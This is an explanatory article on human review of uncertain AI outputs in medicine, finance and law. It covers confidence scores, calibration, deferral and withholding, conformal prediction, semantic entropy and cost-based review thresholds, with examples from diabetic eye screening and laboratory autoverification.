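# Human review of uncertain AI outputs in medicine, finance and law

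## What happens to an output the system is unsure of

In human review of uncertain AI outputs, a person reviews the cases an AI system is most likely to get wrong, while the system handles the rest alone. Hospitals, lenders and law firms use it, or are considering it, for diagnoses, credit decisions and legal advice. It requires a way to tell doubtful cases from safe ones, and a qualified person with time to review the doubtful ones. Computer scientists study how a system can identify doubtful cases under the names "selective prediction" and "the reject option", and how it can hand them to a person under the name "learning to defer".

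Eye screening for people with diabetes is a simple example. Diabetes can damage the retina, at the back of the eye, and patients can lose their sight if nobody finds and treats the damage early. Screening programmes therefore photograph the retina every year or two, and software can now read the photographs.

### One photograph, from camera to result

Suppose a model gives a 62% probability that a patient's retinal photograph shows disease serious enough to refer. The model's *output* is what it produces for a single case, such as the label "disease" with its probability, a recommendation to refuse a loan, or a written answer to a legal question. The *confidence score* is the number for how likely the output is to be right. When there are two possible labels, a simple method is to take the larger of the two probabilities, as *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) did in one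 part of a benchmark of more than 242,000 retinal photographs. Here the probabilities are 62% for disease and 38% for no disease, so the confidence score is 62%. A photograph with a 38% probability of disease gets the same score, but for the label "no disease". Because the larger probability is never below 50%, a score of 62% is near the bottom of the scale. Whether the score can be read literally depends on the model's *calibration*, which is how closely its confidence scores match its actual accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the outputs it scores at 80% are right.

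The organisation that runs the programme sets a *threshold*, and the system puts a *flag* on any output with a confidence score below it. A flagged output cannot go out without further handling. With a threshold of 80%, the system flags every photograph whose probability of disease is between 20% and 80%, including this one. The threshold is different from the cut-off between the labels "disease" and "no disease", which might be 50% or much lower.

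The programme could still release the output without showing how uncertain the result is. IDx-DR, a screening system that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in April 2018, was the first such device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*. The clinic sees either "refer to an eye care professional", if disease is detected, or "rescreen in 12 months", if the result is negative (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). Neither result includes a score, so a nurse cannot tell whether it was a close call. With a cut-off of 50%, the patient at 62% is referred, and a wrong label means an unnecessary visit to a specialist. The patient at 38% is worse off, because the clinic tells them to come back in a year even though, if the model is well calibrated, they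 have a 38% chance of disease.

*Deferral*, which some sectors call escalation or referral, passes the decision to a person. That person gets the photograph and, in some designs, the model's label and score. British screening already has a series of human graders who could receive such a case. The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a second grader who looks at photographs that show damage or are hard to read, and a third who settles disagreements. The patient sees only the final result: recall in a year or two, or more tests and perhaps treatment.

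*Withholding* means giving the user no output on the case. IDx-DR does this when the photographs are too poor to read. The FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, requires the clinic to retest the patient at once or refer them to an eye specialist. In the 2018 summary's main study, 33 of the 892 participants who completed every procedure got an "insufficient quality" result or no output at all. The summary warns that a patient who gets no result with dilated eyes may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract that blocks the view.

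When a system is unsure of an output, it can defer the decision to a person, withhold the output from the user, or do both. Usually both happen while a case waits in a reviewer's queue. But a programme can also release a provisional result while a person checks it, or withhold an output without passing the case to anyone.

Much of the research on confidence scores does not follow cases after the model abstains. *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (Konuk, Welch and colleagues, 2024) points out that if only errors on released cases are counted, a system that releases nothing appears to be the best. It therefore adds the doctors' errors on deferred cases to the model's errors on the cases it kept. The study used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, assessments from 66 doctors, and tissue diagnoses to establish who was right.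 Model and doctors together did better than either alone, but because doctors also make mistakes, deferring cases beyond a certain share made the results worse.

*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026) reports figures on whether to release or defer an output. One model processed 366 photographs, 154 of which showed disease that required referral.

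| What the programme does | Missed disease | False alarms | Photographs left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases all outputs | 3 | 30 | 0 |
| Releases all outputs, with the cut-off for "disease" lowered to 20% | 0 | 67 | 0 |
| Defers the 73 least certain and releases 293 | 0 | 14 | 73 |

Deferral looks clearly best here, but it lowers *coverage*, the share of cases the system handles without a person, to 80%. The last row counts only errors among the 293 released outputs. Mardhani did not test how well a person would read the other 73, an omission that Konuk and colleagues criticize. The result also did not carry over to a second collection of photographs. When Mardhani ran the same model on 1,878 of these photographs without retraining and again deferred a fifth of them, 519 of the released outputs wrongly reported no disease.

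### Four arrangements for review

A low confidence score is only one reason a person might review an output. "Human review" can mean at least four arrangements, which catch different errors.

In review of flagged cases, a person sees only the cases the system flags, as in diabetic eye screening in Scotland. According to *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an external review for the UK National Screening Committee, software called iGradingM reads the photographs first and sends human graders any that show signs of retinopathy or that it cannot grade. The flag depends on the software's label rather than a confidence score, so clear cases of disease go to a person as well as doubtful ones. Human graders don't see disease that the software labels as healthy, and the review lists iGradingM among the systems that are less sensitive than human graders.

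Sign-off review requires a person to approve every output before release. *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* describes how, in medical laboratories that verify results by hand, a technician and then a clinical biochemist look at each result before the clinic receives it. A law firm can likewise require a lawyer to approve a machine-drafted letter of advice before it goes to a client.

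In a sample audit, a person checks a fraction of the outputs after release. English eye screening audits its human graders this way. People read every photograph, and second graders re-read a random 10% of those the first grader called normal. A 2024 proposal to replace the first grader with software would keep the 10% check. The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers suggest a larger sample, at least for a time, if the programme tries the software. As of May 2026, the committee did not recommend automated grading.

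The person affected by a decision cansometimes start the review by appealing. For example, when a lender's system refuses a loan, the applicant may ask for a human to reconsider. Since 2018, European Union data protection law has given people a right to this for certain significant decisions that a machine makes alone.

Suppose a second photograph also shows disease, but the model labels it healthy with 97% confidence. This is a *confident error*, a wrong output with a high score, and no sensible threshold will flag it. If people review only flagged cases, they will see the photograph scored at 62% but not this one. Under sign-off review, a person sees both but may not notice the mistake. A 10% audit has a one in ten chance of including the second photograph, perhaps after the patient has gone home reassured. The patient will probably never appeal, since retinopathy at this stage often causes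 no symptoms and they have no reason to object.

Organisations can combine the arrangements. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital laboratory in Beijing where fixed rules released 75.2% of 57,488 thyroid specimens over three months and held the rest for staff. After the laboratory loosened some limits that had held results needlessly, the share released rose to 77.8%, and the median time to a result fell from 122.1 to 88.6 minutes. During the trial phase, two senior technologists also re-read a random sample of 151 of the 4,540 results that the rules had passed and found none that a person should have stopped. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because zero errors in 151 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an error rate of up to about 2%, or some 90 of the 4,540 results.

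### Why medicine, finance and law share the problem

In medicine, finance and law, a single error can do serious harm, so an organisation cannot simply release every output and apologise for the mistakes. Missed retinopathy can end in blindness. A wrong credit decision can leave a family without a house or with a debt it cannot repay. A client who hears the wrong deadline from a legal adviser can lose the right to bring a claim.

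There are too few qualified reviewers for a person to approve every output. The people competent to check these outputs have trained for years and often need a licence. Just over a million people attended diabetic eye screening in England in 2020/21. Each visit produces at least four photographs, which up to three trained graders may need to read. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* reports a shortage of both biochemistry specialists and technicians in many laboratories. Loan underwriters fit this pattern a little less well than reviewers in medicine and law, because they often work under their employer's licence rather than their own. Their time is still limited, and some mortgage systems already refer only some applications to an underwriter.

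Users often cannot check the output themselves. A patient cannot inspect their own retina, and a tenant who asks whether an eviction notice is valid does not know enough to judge the answer. Economists call such services credence goods, meaning that the buyer may be unable to judge their quality even after receiving them. This particularly weakens review on appeal, which relies on the affected person to notice that something is wrong.

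### Origins in character recognition and laboratory medicine

The formal theory of machines that decline to answer began with character recognition. C. K. Chow, of the Burroughs Corporation, studied how to recognize characters corrupted by poor printing or device noise. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, looked for the system with the lowest expected loss or, alternatively, the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the best rule for rejecting, which depends on how bad a rejection is compared with a mistake, and showed how to calculate a system's error rate from its rejections. Later authors tend to date the idea from this second paper. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace it to 1970, and *Interpretable and Fair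 Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) traces it to the 1970s, although the 1957 abstract already mentions the rejection rate. Hendrickx and colleagues also distinguish between rejecting an input because it is ambiguous, like a smudged character that could be either of two letters, and rejecting it because it is unlike anything in the training data.

Clinical laboratories adopted a similar arrangement because their staff had too many reports to check. In *The performance of the knowledge-based system VALAB revisited*, Valdiguie and colleagues (1996) recall that the "tedious work" of checking reports had overwhelmed a large hospital laboratory in 1988, and that they designed a program of expert rules to take it over. They wanted its checks to be equivalent to the laboratory director's, and the rules considered repeated results, related tests, the patient's age and sex, and the department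 that had ordered the test. CLSI, an American standards body, published a first general guideline, *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Test Results*, in 2006. Under the current Croatian guidance, *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025), the computer releases a result only if it satisfies every rule, and a value that signals urgent danger always goes to a person, who reports it to the clinician immediately. These rules need no confidence score because they test whether a result is plausible, but a plausible result can still belong to the wrong patient. To guard against that, laboratories compare each result with the same patient's previous one and hold it if the change is too large, though they cannot do this on a patient's first visit.

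## How a system detects that it is unsure, and what it misses

Diagnostic models and language models usually lack plausibility rules like those laboratories use, so an organisation needs a score that tends to be lower when the output is wrong to flag doubtful outputs. It can get this score from the model's own probabilities, by comparing several models' outputs, or by asking one model the same question several times.

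### The probability behind a label

A classifier, a model that chooses among fixed labels, first computes a raw number for each label. A standard formula raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities that add up to 100%. Suppose the raw numbers for the retinal photograph with a 62% probability of disease were 2.0 for "disease" and 1.5 for "no disease". The formula turns them into 7.39 and 4.48, and 7.39 divided by their sum is 62%. The formula would also split 100% between these two labels for a photograph of a cat.

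A language model can act as a classifier on multiple-choice questions. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 1,552 questions from the Spanish exam that ranks doctors for specialist training posts. The researchers measured the probability that each model gave to each option number as the start of its reply, and used the highest as the confidence score. The models were right 62% to 76% of the time, but their average confidence scores ranged from 91% to 99%.

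These models were badly calibrated. Their expected calibration error, the usual measure, was 0.21 to 0.29, where 0 is perfect. To compute it, researchers sort outputs into bands by score, find the gap between average score and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bands. Poor calibration is fairly easy to correct. If answers scored around 95% were right 70% of the time in the past, a hospital can treat a new score of 95% as a 70% chance of being right. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues did much the same when they estimated each model's chance of being right from its record on other years' exams.

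Correcting the scale does little to change the order of the cases, though, and the order determines how many errors a threshold can catch. Researchers measure how well scores order the cases with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The three larger models reached 0.80 and the smallest 0.76. One of them, MedGemma-27B, is a version of Gemma-3-27B with extra medical training. Its confidence scores were lower than Gemma-3-27B's and its calibration error was smaller, but its AUROC was practically the same, so a hospital that chose it for its lower scores would be no better at catching errors. It also got slightly more questions wrong.

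### What a threshold achieves

The table shows how a well-calibrated system with two labels would handle 1,000 invented cases. In each row, the threshold is at the bottom of that row's band, so the system releases cases in that band or above and flags the rest.

| Confidence band | Cases in band | Wrong in band | Total released | Wrong among released | Error rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
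| 90–100% | 500 | 20 | 500 | 20 | 4.0% |
| 80–90% | 200 | 30 | 700 | 50 | 7.1% |
| 70–80% | 120 | 30 | 820 | 80 | 9.8% |
| 60–70% | 100 | 35 | 920 | 115 | 12.5% |
| 50–60% | 80 | 36 | 1,000 | 151 | 15.1% |

If the system releases everything, coverage is 100% and 15.1% of outputs are wrong. A threshold of 60% sends 80 cases to a person, and nearly half of them (36) are wrong. Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% sends another 200 cases, of which only 30 are wrong. The error rate among released outputs is then 4%, but coverage is down to 50%. The top band still contains 20 errors, and a person would have to review 25 cases per error to find them all. Review lowers the error rate in this way only if wrong outputs tend to get lower scores. If the scores ranked cases at random, the error rate among released outputs would stay around 15% however many cases the system flagged.

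### Disagreement among several models

Developers can also train the same kind of model several times, with different portions of the data or a different random start, and compare the results. If the models disagree about a case, the training data probably did not determine the answer. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* (Fransen, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) tested this on MRI scans. The system has 15 submodels, trained on 7,756 examinations from one Dutch hospital, and each scores the likelihood of clinically significant cancer. For one patient, the scores had an average of 0.70 and a spread (standard deviation) of 0.05. For another, the average was 0.57 and the spread 0.25, which means the submodels disagreed widely.

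One study compared two ways to flag a scan as uncertain, by an average close to 0.5 or by a large spread. Using the spread looked slightly better at two of three hospitals, but the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison is also hard to interpret because about a third of scans counted as certain using the spread, compared with about two thirds using the average.

They then used data from 1,612 visits at the three hospitals to simulate a service in which the system reports the scans with the smallest spread and radiologists read the others. The system had to maintain the radiologists' sensitivity, which is the share of significant cancers they find. It could lose some specificity, which is the share of patients without significant cancer whom the reading correctly clears. When specificity was allowed to fall by 10 percentage points, the radiologists' workload fell by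 20% at one centre and 10% at another, but did not fall significantly at the third. When specificity was allowed to fall by 5 points, workload did not fall significantly at any centre.

The looser margin is a large concession. At the first centre, it meant accepting a specificity of 48% instead of 58%, or up to ten more false alarms for every 100 men without significant cancer. A false alarm can lead to a biopsy, so saving radiologists' time could mean more unnecessary biopsies for patients. The estimate of time saved may also be too high, because it excludes scans that the software failed to process, which might take radiologists longer than average.

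### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right label. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps and applies them to language models answering medical exam questions. The user first chooses how often the set may miss the right label, say 10% of the time. The system then runs on a set of calibration cases with known answers and, for each case, records 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right label. The cut-off is the value that about 90% of these numbers do not exceed. For a new case, the set includes every label for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the cut-off.

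Suppose the cut-off is 0.70, so a label needs a probability of at least 30%. The retinal photograph with 62% for disease and 38% for no disease gets both labels, so a person should look at it. The diseased photograph that the model labelled healthy with 97% confidence gets only "no disease", so the system would release that result.

In symbols, the guarantee is P(*y* ∈ *C*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − *α*, where *C*(*x*) is the set for case *x*, *y* is the right label and *α* is the chosen miss rate. Statisticians call this probability "coverage", a term also used, in a different sense, for the share of cases a system handles without a person. Saka (2026) notes in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* that the guarantee requires no account of how the evidence works and can be applied to any score, but it assumes exchangeability. Roughly, this means that the order of the calibration cases and the new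 cases carries no information, as with cards from one shuffled deck. A hospital that calibrates on last year's patients and then buys a different scanner may have broken that assumption.

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies to all cases together, so the error rate can be higher among the cases that no person reviews. With two possible labels, a set that contains both cannot miss, so every miss falls on a case with a single label. If 500 of 1,000 cases get both labels and go to a person, a miss rate of 10% allows 100 misses, all among the 500 cases that the system releases. The error rate among those 500 would be 20%.

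An organisation can limit the error rate among released outputs by calibrating the threshold. In the method of *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), the system measures the error rate on calibration cases at each possible threshold and adds a margin in case those cases had unusually few errors by chance. It then picks the threshold that releases the most answers while keeping the total below the target.

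Results on real questions are mixed. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested sets of answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time, using questions from six common medical specialties. Three open models with 70 billion parameters reached 85.5%, 90.1% and 93.8%. Llama-3.1-70B, the one that fell short, had the smallest sets, averaging barely more than one answer.

Saka, who works for the legal AI company JudicialMind, predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and the sets met their targets in every arrangement he tried. In a test on 1,000 cases, his tuned system was right on 96.8% of the cases it released, and its released errors came to 0.5% of all cases. These figures imply that it released only about 16% of cases. A system that always answered "violation" would have been right on 89.8% of the 1,000 cases.

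### Checks on the input

A separate check can test the input before anyone relies on the output. It might test whether a photograph is sharp enough, whether a loan application lacks proof of income, or whether a scan resembles those in the training data. IDx-DR, for example, does not grade poor-quality retinal photographs. Such checks can catch cases where the model would have produced a high score from bad input.

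Accuracy figures cannot show that a model used the material it was given. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested this with 171 exam questions that came with a clinical image. Gemma-3-27B answered 67.8% correctly with the right image, 69.6% with no image and 67.3% with an image from another question. The text alone was enough for more than half the questions, so the result partly reflects the exam. Still, a reviewer could not tell from the accuracy figures that the model had seen the wrong image.

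### Signals from a language model's answers

The simplest way to detect uncertainty is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number along with its answer. This works even when the company that runs the model does not reveal the model's probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared models by their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, where lower is better. Scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was if anything underconfident, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Two models scored better than the human tester.

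Saka asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for the probability of a violation in each of 200 human rights cases, half of which had one. Their calibration errors were 0.16 and 0.21. Their AUROCs, 0.83 and 0.85, measure how well they separated violations from non-violations, not how well they separated their own right answers from wrong ones. A simple model based only on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.84.

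Developers of open models can also read the probability a model gives to each word it writes. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (Baratov, van Stein and Verberne, 2026) tested ten open models on 2,091 pairs of a contract and a statement. The models had to decide whether the contract supported the statement, contradicted it or did not mention it. The best model, Gemma-4 26B, was right 81% of the time. But only two small models gave reliably higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones for all three types of answer, and Gemma-4 26B did so for none. This may be partly because the models wrote an explanation first, which could have already settled the answer, right or wrong.

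Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and see whether the answers agree. The idea, described in *HalluScan* (2026), is that correct answers tend to be more stable. The same answer can be worded in many ways, so *semantic entropy* groups answers that mean the same thing before measuring how much they vary. In the example from *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025), "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" go in one group. A language model usually does the grouping, putting two answers together if each implies the other.

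Suppose a tenant asks how long they have to respond to an eviction notice. Ten attempts produce "14 days" four times, "two weeks" three times, "30 days" twice and "7 days" once. The first two mean the same, so there are three groups, with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. To get the entropy, multiply each share by its logarithm, add the results and reverse the sign:

−(0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.2 × log 0.2 + 0.1 × log 0.1) ≈ 0.11 + 0.14 + 0.10 = 0.35

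With logarithms to base 10, the entropy of ten attempts is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they all differ. Without the grouping, it would be 0.56 here, because differences in wording alone would count as doubt. *Calibrated?* (2026) turns entropy into a confidence score by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1, which would give 0.65 here.

In *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) tried this on 706 questions about medical images, with 15 attempts per question. They kept only questions with an entropy of 0.3 or less. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, with 334 questions left, and GPT-4.1's rose from 54.8% to about 68%, with 499 left. (The paper prints 63.8% for GPT-4.1, but its figures for the two sets of images give 68.3%.) The procedure took GPT-4o about six seconds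 and 72 cents per question.

Much of GPT-4o's improvement came from the filter removing one difficult type of question, which was what was abnormal in an image. GPT-4o got only 14% of these questions right, and the filter removed 114 of the 125. That is useful, but less impressive than picking out the wrong answers among questions of similar difficulty.

Testoni and Calixto compared several signals of uncertainty for ten open models on 1,810 clinical questions. Semantic entropy did best overall, though how well it worked depended on the specialty and the type of question. For models that write out their reasoning, they also trained a simple formula on the length of the reasoning, the number of self-directed questions in it and the number of times "Wait" appeared. This formula did almost as well as semantic entropy and needed only one attempt per question.

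A second model can also mark the first model's answer, but it makes errors of its own. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to mark the reasons that models gave for rejecting wrong options. In one example it marked three of the four models wrong even though their reasoning matched the physician's, apparently because the option contained a negative. Agreement among judges does not prove that they are accurate either. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes an answer from a Thai bar exam to which three models gave 5.5, 5.5 and 6 points, while three human examiners gave 1, 7 and 8. The models' marks alone would not have shown that the answer was disputed. The examiner who gave 1 point objected that the answer left out the decisive section of the law.

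### Confident errors

None of these signals helps with a wrong output that looks certain. To see how common such errors are, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, asked several models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and had them state their confidence in each answer. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the share of errors that an 80% confidence threshold would miss.

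| Model | Right answers | Average stated confidence | Wrong answers | Wrong with confidence of 80% or more | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 17.2% | 3.4% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 21.6% | 18.0% | 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 29.4% | 24.8% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 50.2% | 49.8% | 99% |

GPT-5 (2025) is only slightly more accurate than GPT-4o (2024), but a confidence threshold would be far more useful with it. Reviewers may have more answers to check, though, because GPT-5's average confidence of 81% suggests that many of its right answers also fall below 80%. For the other three models, a threshold of 80% would be close to useless.

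A correct answer can also have a high confidence score when the reasoning behind it is bad. In the Spanish exam study, the judge marked at least one reason for rejecting a wrong option as medically unsound in 13% to 38% of the correct answers, depending on the model. The confidence scores were no lower for these answers. The judge's mistakes probably inflate the figures, but a doctor who relied on the explanations could still be misled.

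One cause of confident errors is missing information. Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option in each question with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose that option in only 19% of cases and GPT-4o in 38%. GPT-5 did lower its stated confidence, to 69% on average, so a confidence threshold of 80% would still have caught most of its wrong answers, but it would have missed about 70% of GPT-4o's. Removing the correct option is not quite the same as leaving out part of a patient's history. Machcha and colleagues came closer by deleting key details from the questions themselves, which raised the models' uncertainty only a little. Adding an explicit option to abstain raised it much more. If a model reacts so weakly to missing facts, someone else has to check that the facts are there. The same concern applies to AI prescribing in Utah when patient records are incomplete.

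A threshold also becomes less reliable when later cases differ from those used to set it. In the ovarian ultrasound study, Konuk and colleagues found that a threshold chosen at familiar hospitals sent too few cases to doctors at hospitals the model had not seen before. The problem was smaller for new ultrasound machines. In the prostate study, the best cut-off for the spread was 0.094 at one hospital and 0.037 at another. In law, one of Saka's methods had the court's usual rate of violations, about 90%, built into its calculation. On a sample where only half the cases had a violation, the method raised the calibration error for Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.16 to 0.46.

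The problem can also arise within one hospital if a model's scores are less reliable for some patients than for others. *Calibrated?* reports that mentions of a patient's sexual orientation or religion distort the accuracy and confidence of language models on medical questions. A single threshold would then protect some patients less well than others.

Comparing repeated answers misses an error that every attempt shares. If the ten answers to the tenant had all been "30 days", the entropy would have been 0 whether or not 30 days was right. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports a case of five identical wrong answers with an entropy of 0. Shared errors are especially likely when the model has learned a common mistake. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on questions about popular misconceptions and got an AUROC of 0.58, not much better than chance (0.5).

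Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree is also less effective at catching false answers that draw on what the model has learned about the subject. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), agreement among five attempts distinguished these from true answers with an AUROC of only about 0.62, compared with about 0.84 for false answers that had little connection to such knowledge. This is discouraging for medicine and law, where a plausible answer that confuses two related drugs or statutes is an obvious danger.

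Shared errors limit how far flagging can reduce the error rate among released answers. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) gave biomedical questions to Ministral 8B, a small open model. With entropy alone, no threshold brought that error rate down to 15% without flagging nearly every answer. They lowered the minimum error rate by adding a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether the answer will be right. The probe must be trained on examples with known answers. The researchers tested it only on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

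### Flagging by fixed rules

A fixed rule flags certain kinds of cases for review, whatever their score. A hospital might send every patient with chest pain to a doctor, and every recommendation on the blood thinner warfarin to a pharmacist, because the dose that works is close to the dose that harms. A lender might refer all loans above a certain sum, and a legal advice service all questions about deportation. The laboratories that always send dangerous values to a person use this kind of rule.

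Rules that send every case in a category to a person need no calibration, and staff can tell in advance which cases they will get. Such rules also send the model's confident errors to review, as long as they fall within the category. For example, a hospital could flag all questions about speech and language pathology, because in Testoni and Calixto's results all ten models answered only 27% to 35% of them correctly, when guessing among the four options would give 25%. But people then have to review many easy cases, and errors outside the category go through.

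On 500 of Wienholt and colleagues' questions, GPT-4.1 got 184 wrong. The entropy filter flagged 127 questions and left 89 errors among the 373 it released. Flagging all 125 questions about abnormalities would have done better, leaving 75 errors among 375, but someone would first have had to test the model and find that it was weak on abnormalities.

The entropy filter can also run on the 375 questions that the rule lets through. It then flags another 33, of which the model answered 14 wrong. That leaves 61 errors among 342 released answers (18%). On all 61, the model had mostly given the same answer across its 15 attempts.

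## When a review is worth its cost

An organisation that flags doubtful outputs still has to decide how doubtful an output must be before a person should review it. It can work this out from the loss an error causes, the cost of a review and the reviewer's own error rate.

### The review threshold

Suppose an output has a chance *p* of being wrong, and a wrong output causes a loss *L*. Releasing it then costs *pL* on average. A review costs *c*, which covers the reviewer's time and any harm from the delay. Reviewers make mistakes too. If a reviewer gets a share *h* of the flagged cases wrong, and those errors do as much damage as the system's, sending a case to review costs *c* + *hL* on average. Review therefore pays when

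*pL* > *c* + *hL*

or, after dividing both sides by *L*,

*p* > *h* + *c*/*L*.

Say an error costs $20,000, a review costs $40 and the reviewer is wrong on 3% of flagged cases. Then *c*/*L* is 0.2%, and review pays when the chance of error is above 3.2%, which means a calibrated confidence score below 96.8%. Almost all of the 3.2% comes from the reviewer's mistakes, so even free reviews would only lower it to 3%. With a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, the chance of error would have to be above 10.2% for review to pay.

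If an error costs only $500, the price of the review matters much more. *c*/*L* is then 8%, and review pays above 11% with the better reviewer and above 18% with the worse one. *c*/*L* equals *h* when *L* is *c*/*h*, or about $1,333 for the better reviewer. When errors cost much more than that, an organisation gains more from accurate reviewers than from cheap ones.

The table applies the rule to the 1,000 invented cases from the discussion of thresholds, where the error rate was 4% in the top confidence band and 45% in the bottom one.

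| Loss per error | Reviewer's error rate | Review if chance of error is above | Cases reviewed | Total cost | Cost if nobody reviews | Cost if a person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 3% | 3.2% | 1,000 | $640,000 | $3,020,000 | $640,000 |
| $20,000 | 10% | 10.2% | 500 | $1,420,000 | $3,020,000 | $2,040,000 |
| $500 | 3% | 11% | 500 | $37,500 | $75,500 | $55,000 |
| $500 | 10% | 18% | 300 | $52,000 | $75,500 | $90,000 |

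In the second row, the 500 most confident outputs contain 20 errors. A reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time would leave 50 errors in the same cases, so reviewing them does harm even before anyone pays for it. The ultrasound study by Konuk and colleagues found the same effect. In the last row, reviewing everything costs more than reviewing nothing. (The table treats each band as a block. With finer scores, some outputs in the top band would be safe enough to release even in the first row.)

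The error rate *h* has to be the reviewer's rate on flagged cases. These are usually harder than average, so using the reviewer's overall error rate tends to make review look better than it is.

Different errors also rarely cost the same. Suppose a missed case of retinopathy costs $20,000 and an unnecessary referral costs $500, while a review still costs $40 and the reviewer gets 3% of cases wrong whether or not there is disease. The same comparison then favours review when the probability of disease is between about 0.3% and 41%. A photograph at 2% should go to a reviewer, while one at 62% should lead to a referral without review. Reviewing the second photograph might prevent an unnecessary referral, but the 3% chance of wrongly clearing a diseased eye costs more on average than that would save. A threshold on confidence alone cannot produce both results, because the model is more confident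 that the first photograph is healthy (98%) than that the second is diseased (62%).

### Chow's rule

If the reviewer never makes a mistake, *h* is zero and review is worth its cost when *p* is above *c*/*L*. This is the rule Chow published in 1970, with review in place of rejection. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the usual modern form, in which an error costs 1, a rejection costs *c*, and a case is rejected if its most probable label has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. Hendrickx and colleagues also include a cost for correct outputs. If *C*c, *C*r and *C*e are the costs of a correct output, a rejection and an error, the same reasoning gives rejection when *p* is above (*C*r − *C*c) / (*C*e − *C*c).

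*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two labels and *c* = 0.2, in which the system abstains when the probability of the positive label is between 20% and 80%. The retinal screening example had the same range, with its threshold of 80%. Under Chow's rule, that threshold is right only if a review costs a fifth as much as an error. If a review costs $40, an error would have to cost $200, which is far too low for a missed case of retinopathy.

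The rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain mistakes, and proposed separate thresholds for different labels. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that the true probabilities are usually unknown in real problems. If a hospital set a threshold of 96.8% on the raw scores of the overconfident models in the Spanish exam study, it would release many answers with far more than a 3.2% chance of error.

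However, an organisation only needs to know which side of the threshold each probability is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that if the threshold is 80%, the decision is the same whether the probability is 88% or 96%. Finding this out can still take a lot of data when the threshold is strict. If a hospital checks 500 outputs with similar scores and finds 20 wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 6%, so with a threshold of 3.2% the hospital still could not tell whether those outputs need review.

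### Passing on the cases where the person does better

So far, we have treated *h* as the same for every flagged case. In reality, some cases that are hard for a model are easy for a doctor, and vice versa. The value of a review therefore depends on the difference between the doctor's and the model's chances of error on that particular case.

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about one patient and the doctor has a 35% chance. For a second patient, the model's chance is 10% and the doctor's is 2%. A system that flags the least certain outputs sends the first patient's case to the doctor. If an error costs $20,000 and a review costs $40, reviewing that case raises the expected cost by $1,040. Reviewing the second patient's case instead would have lowered it by $1,560.

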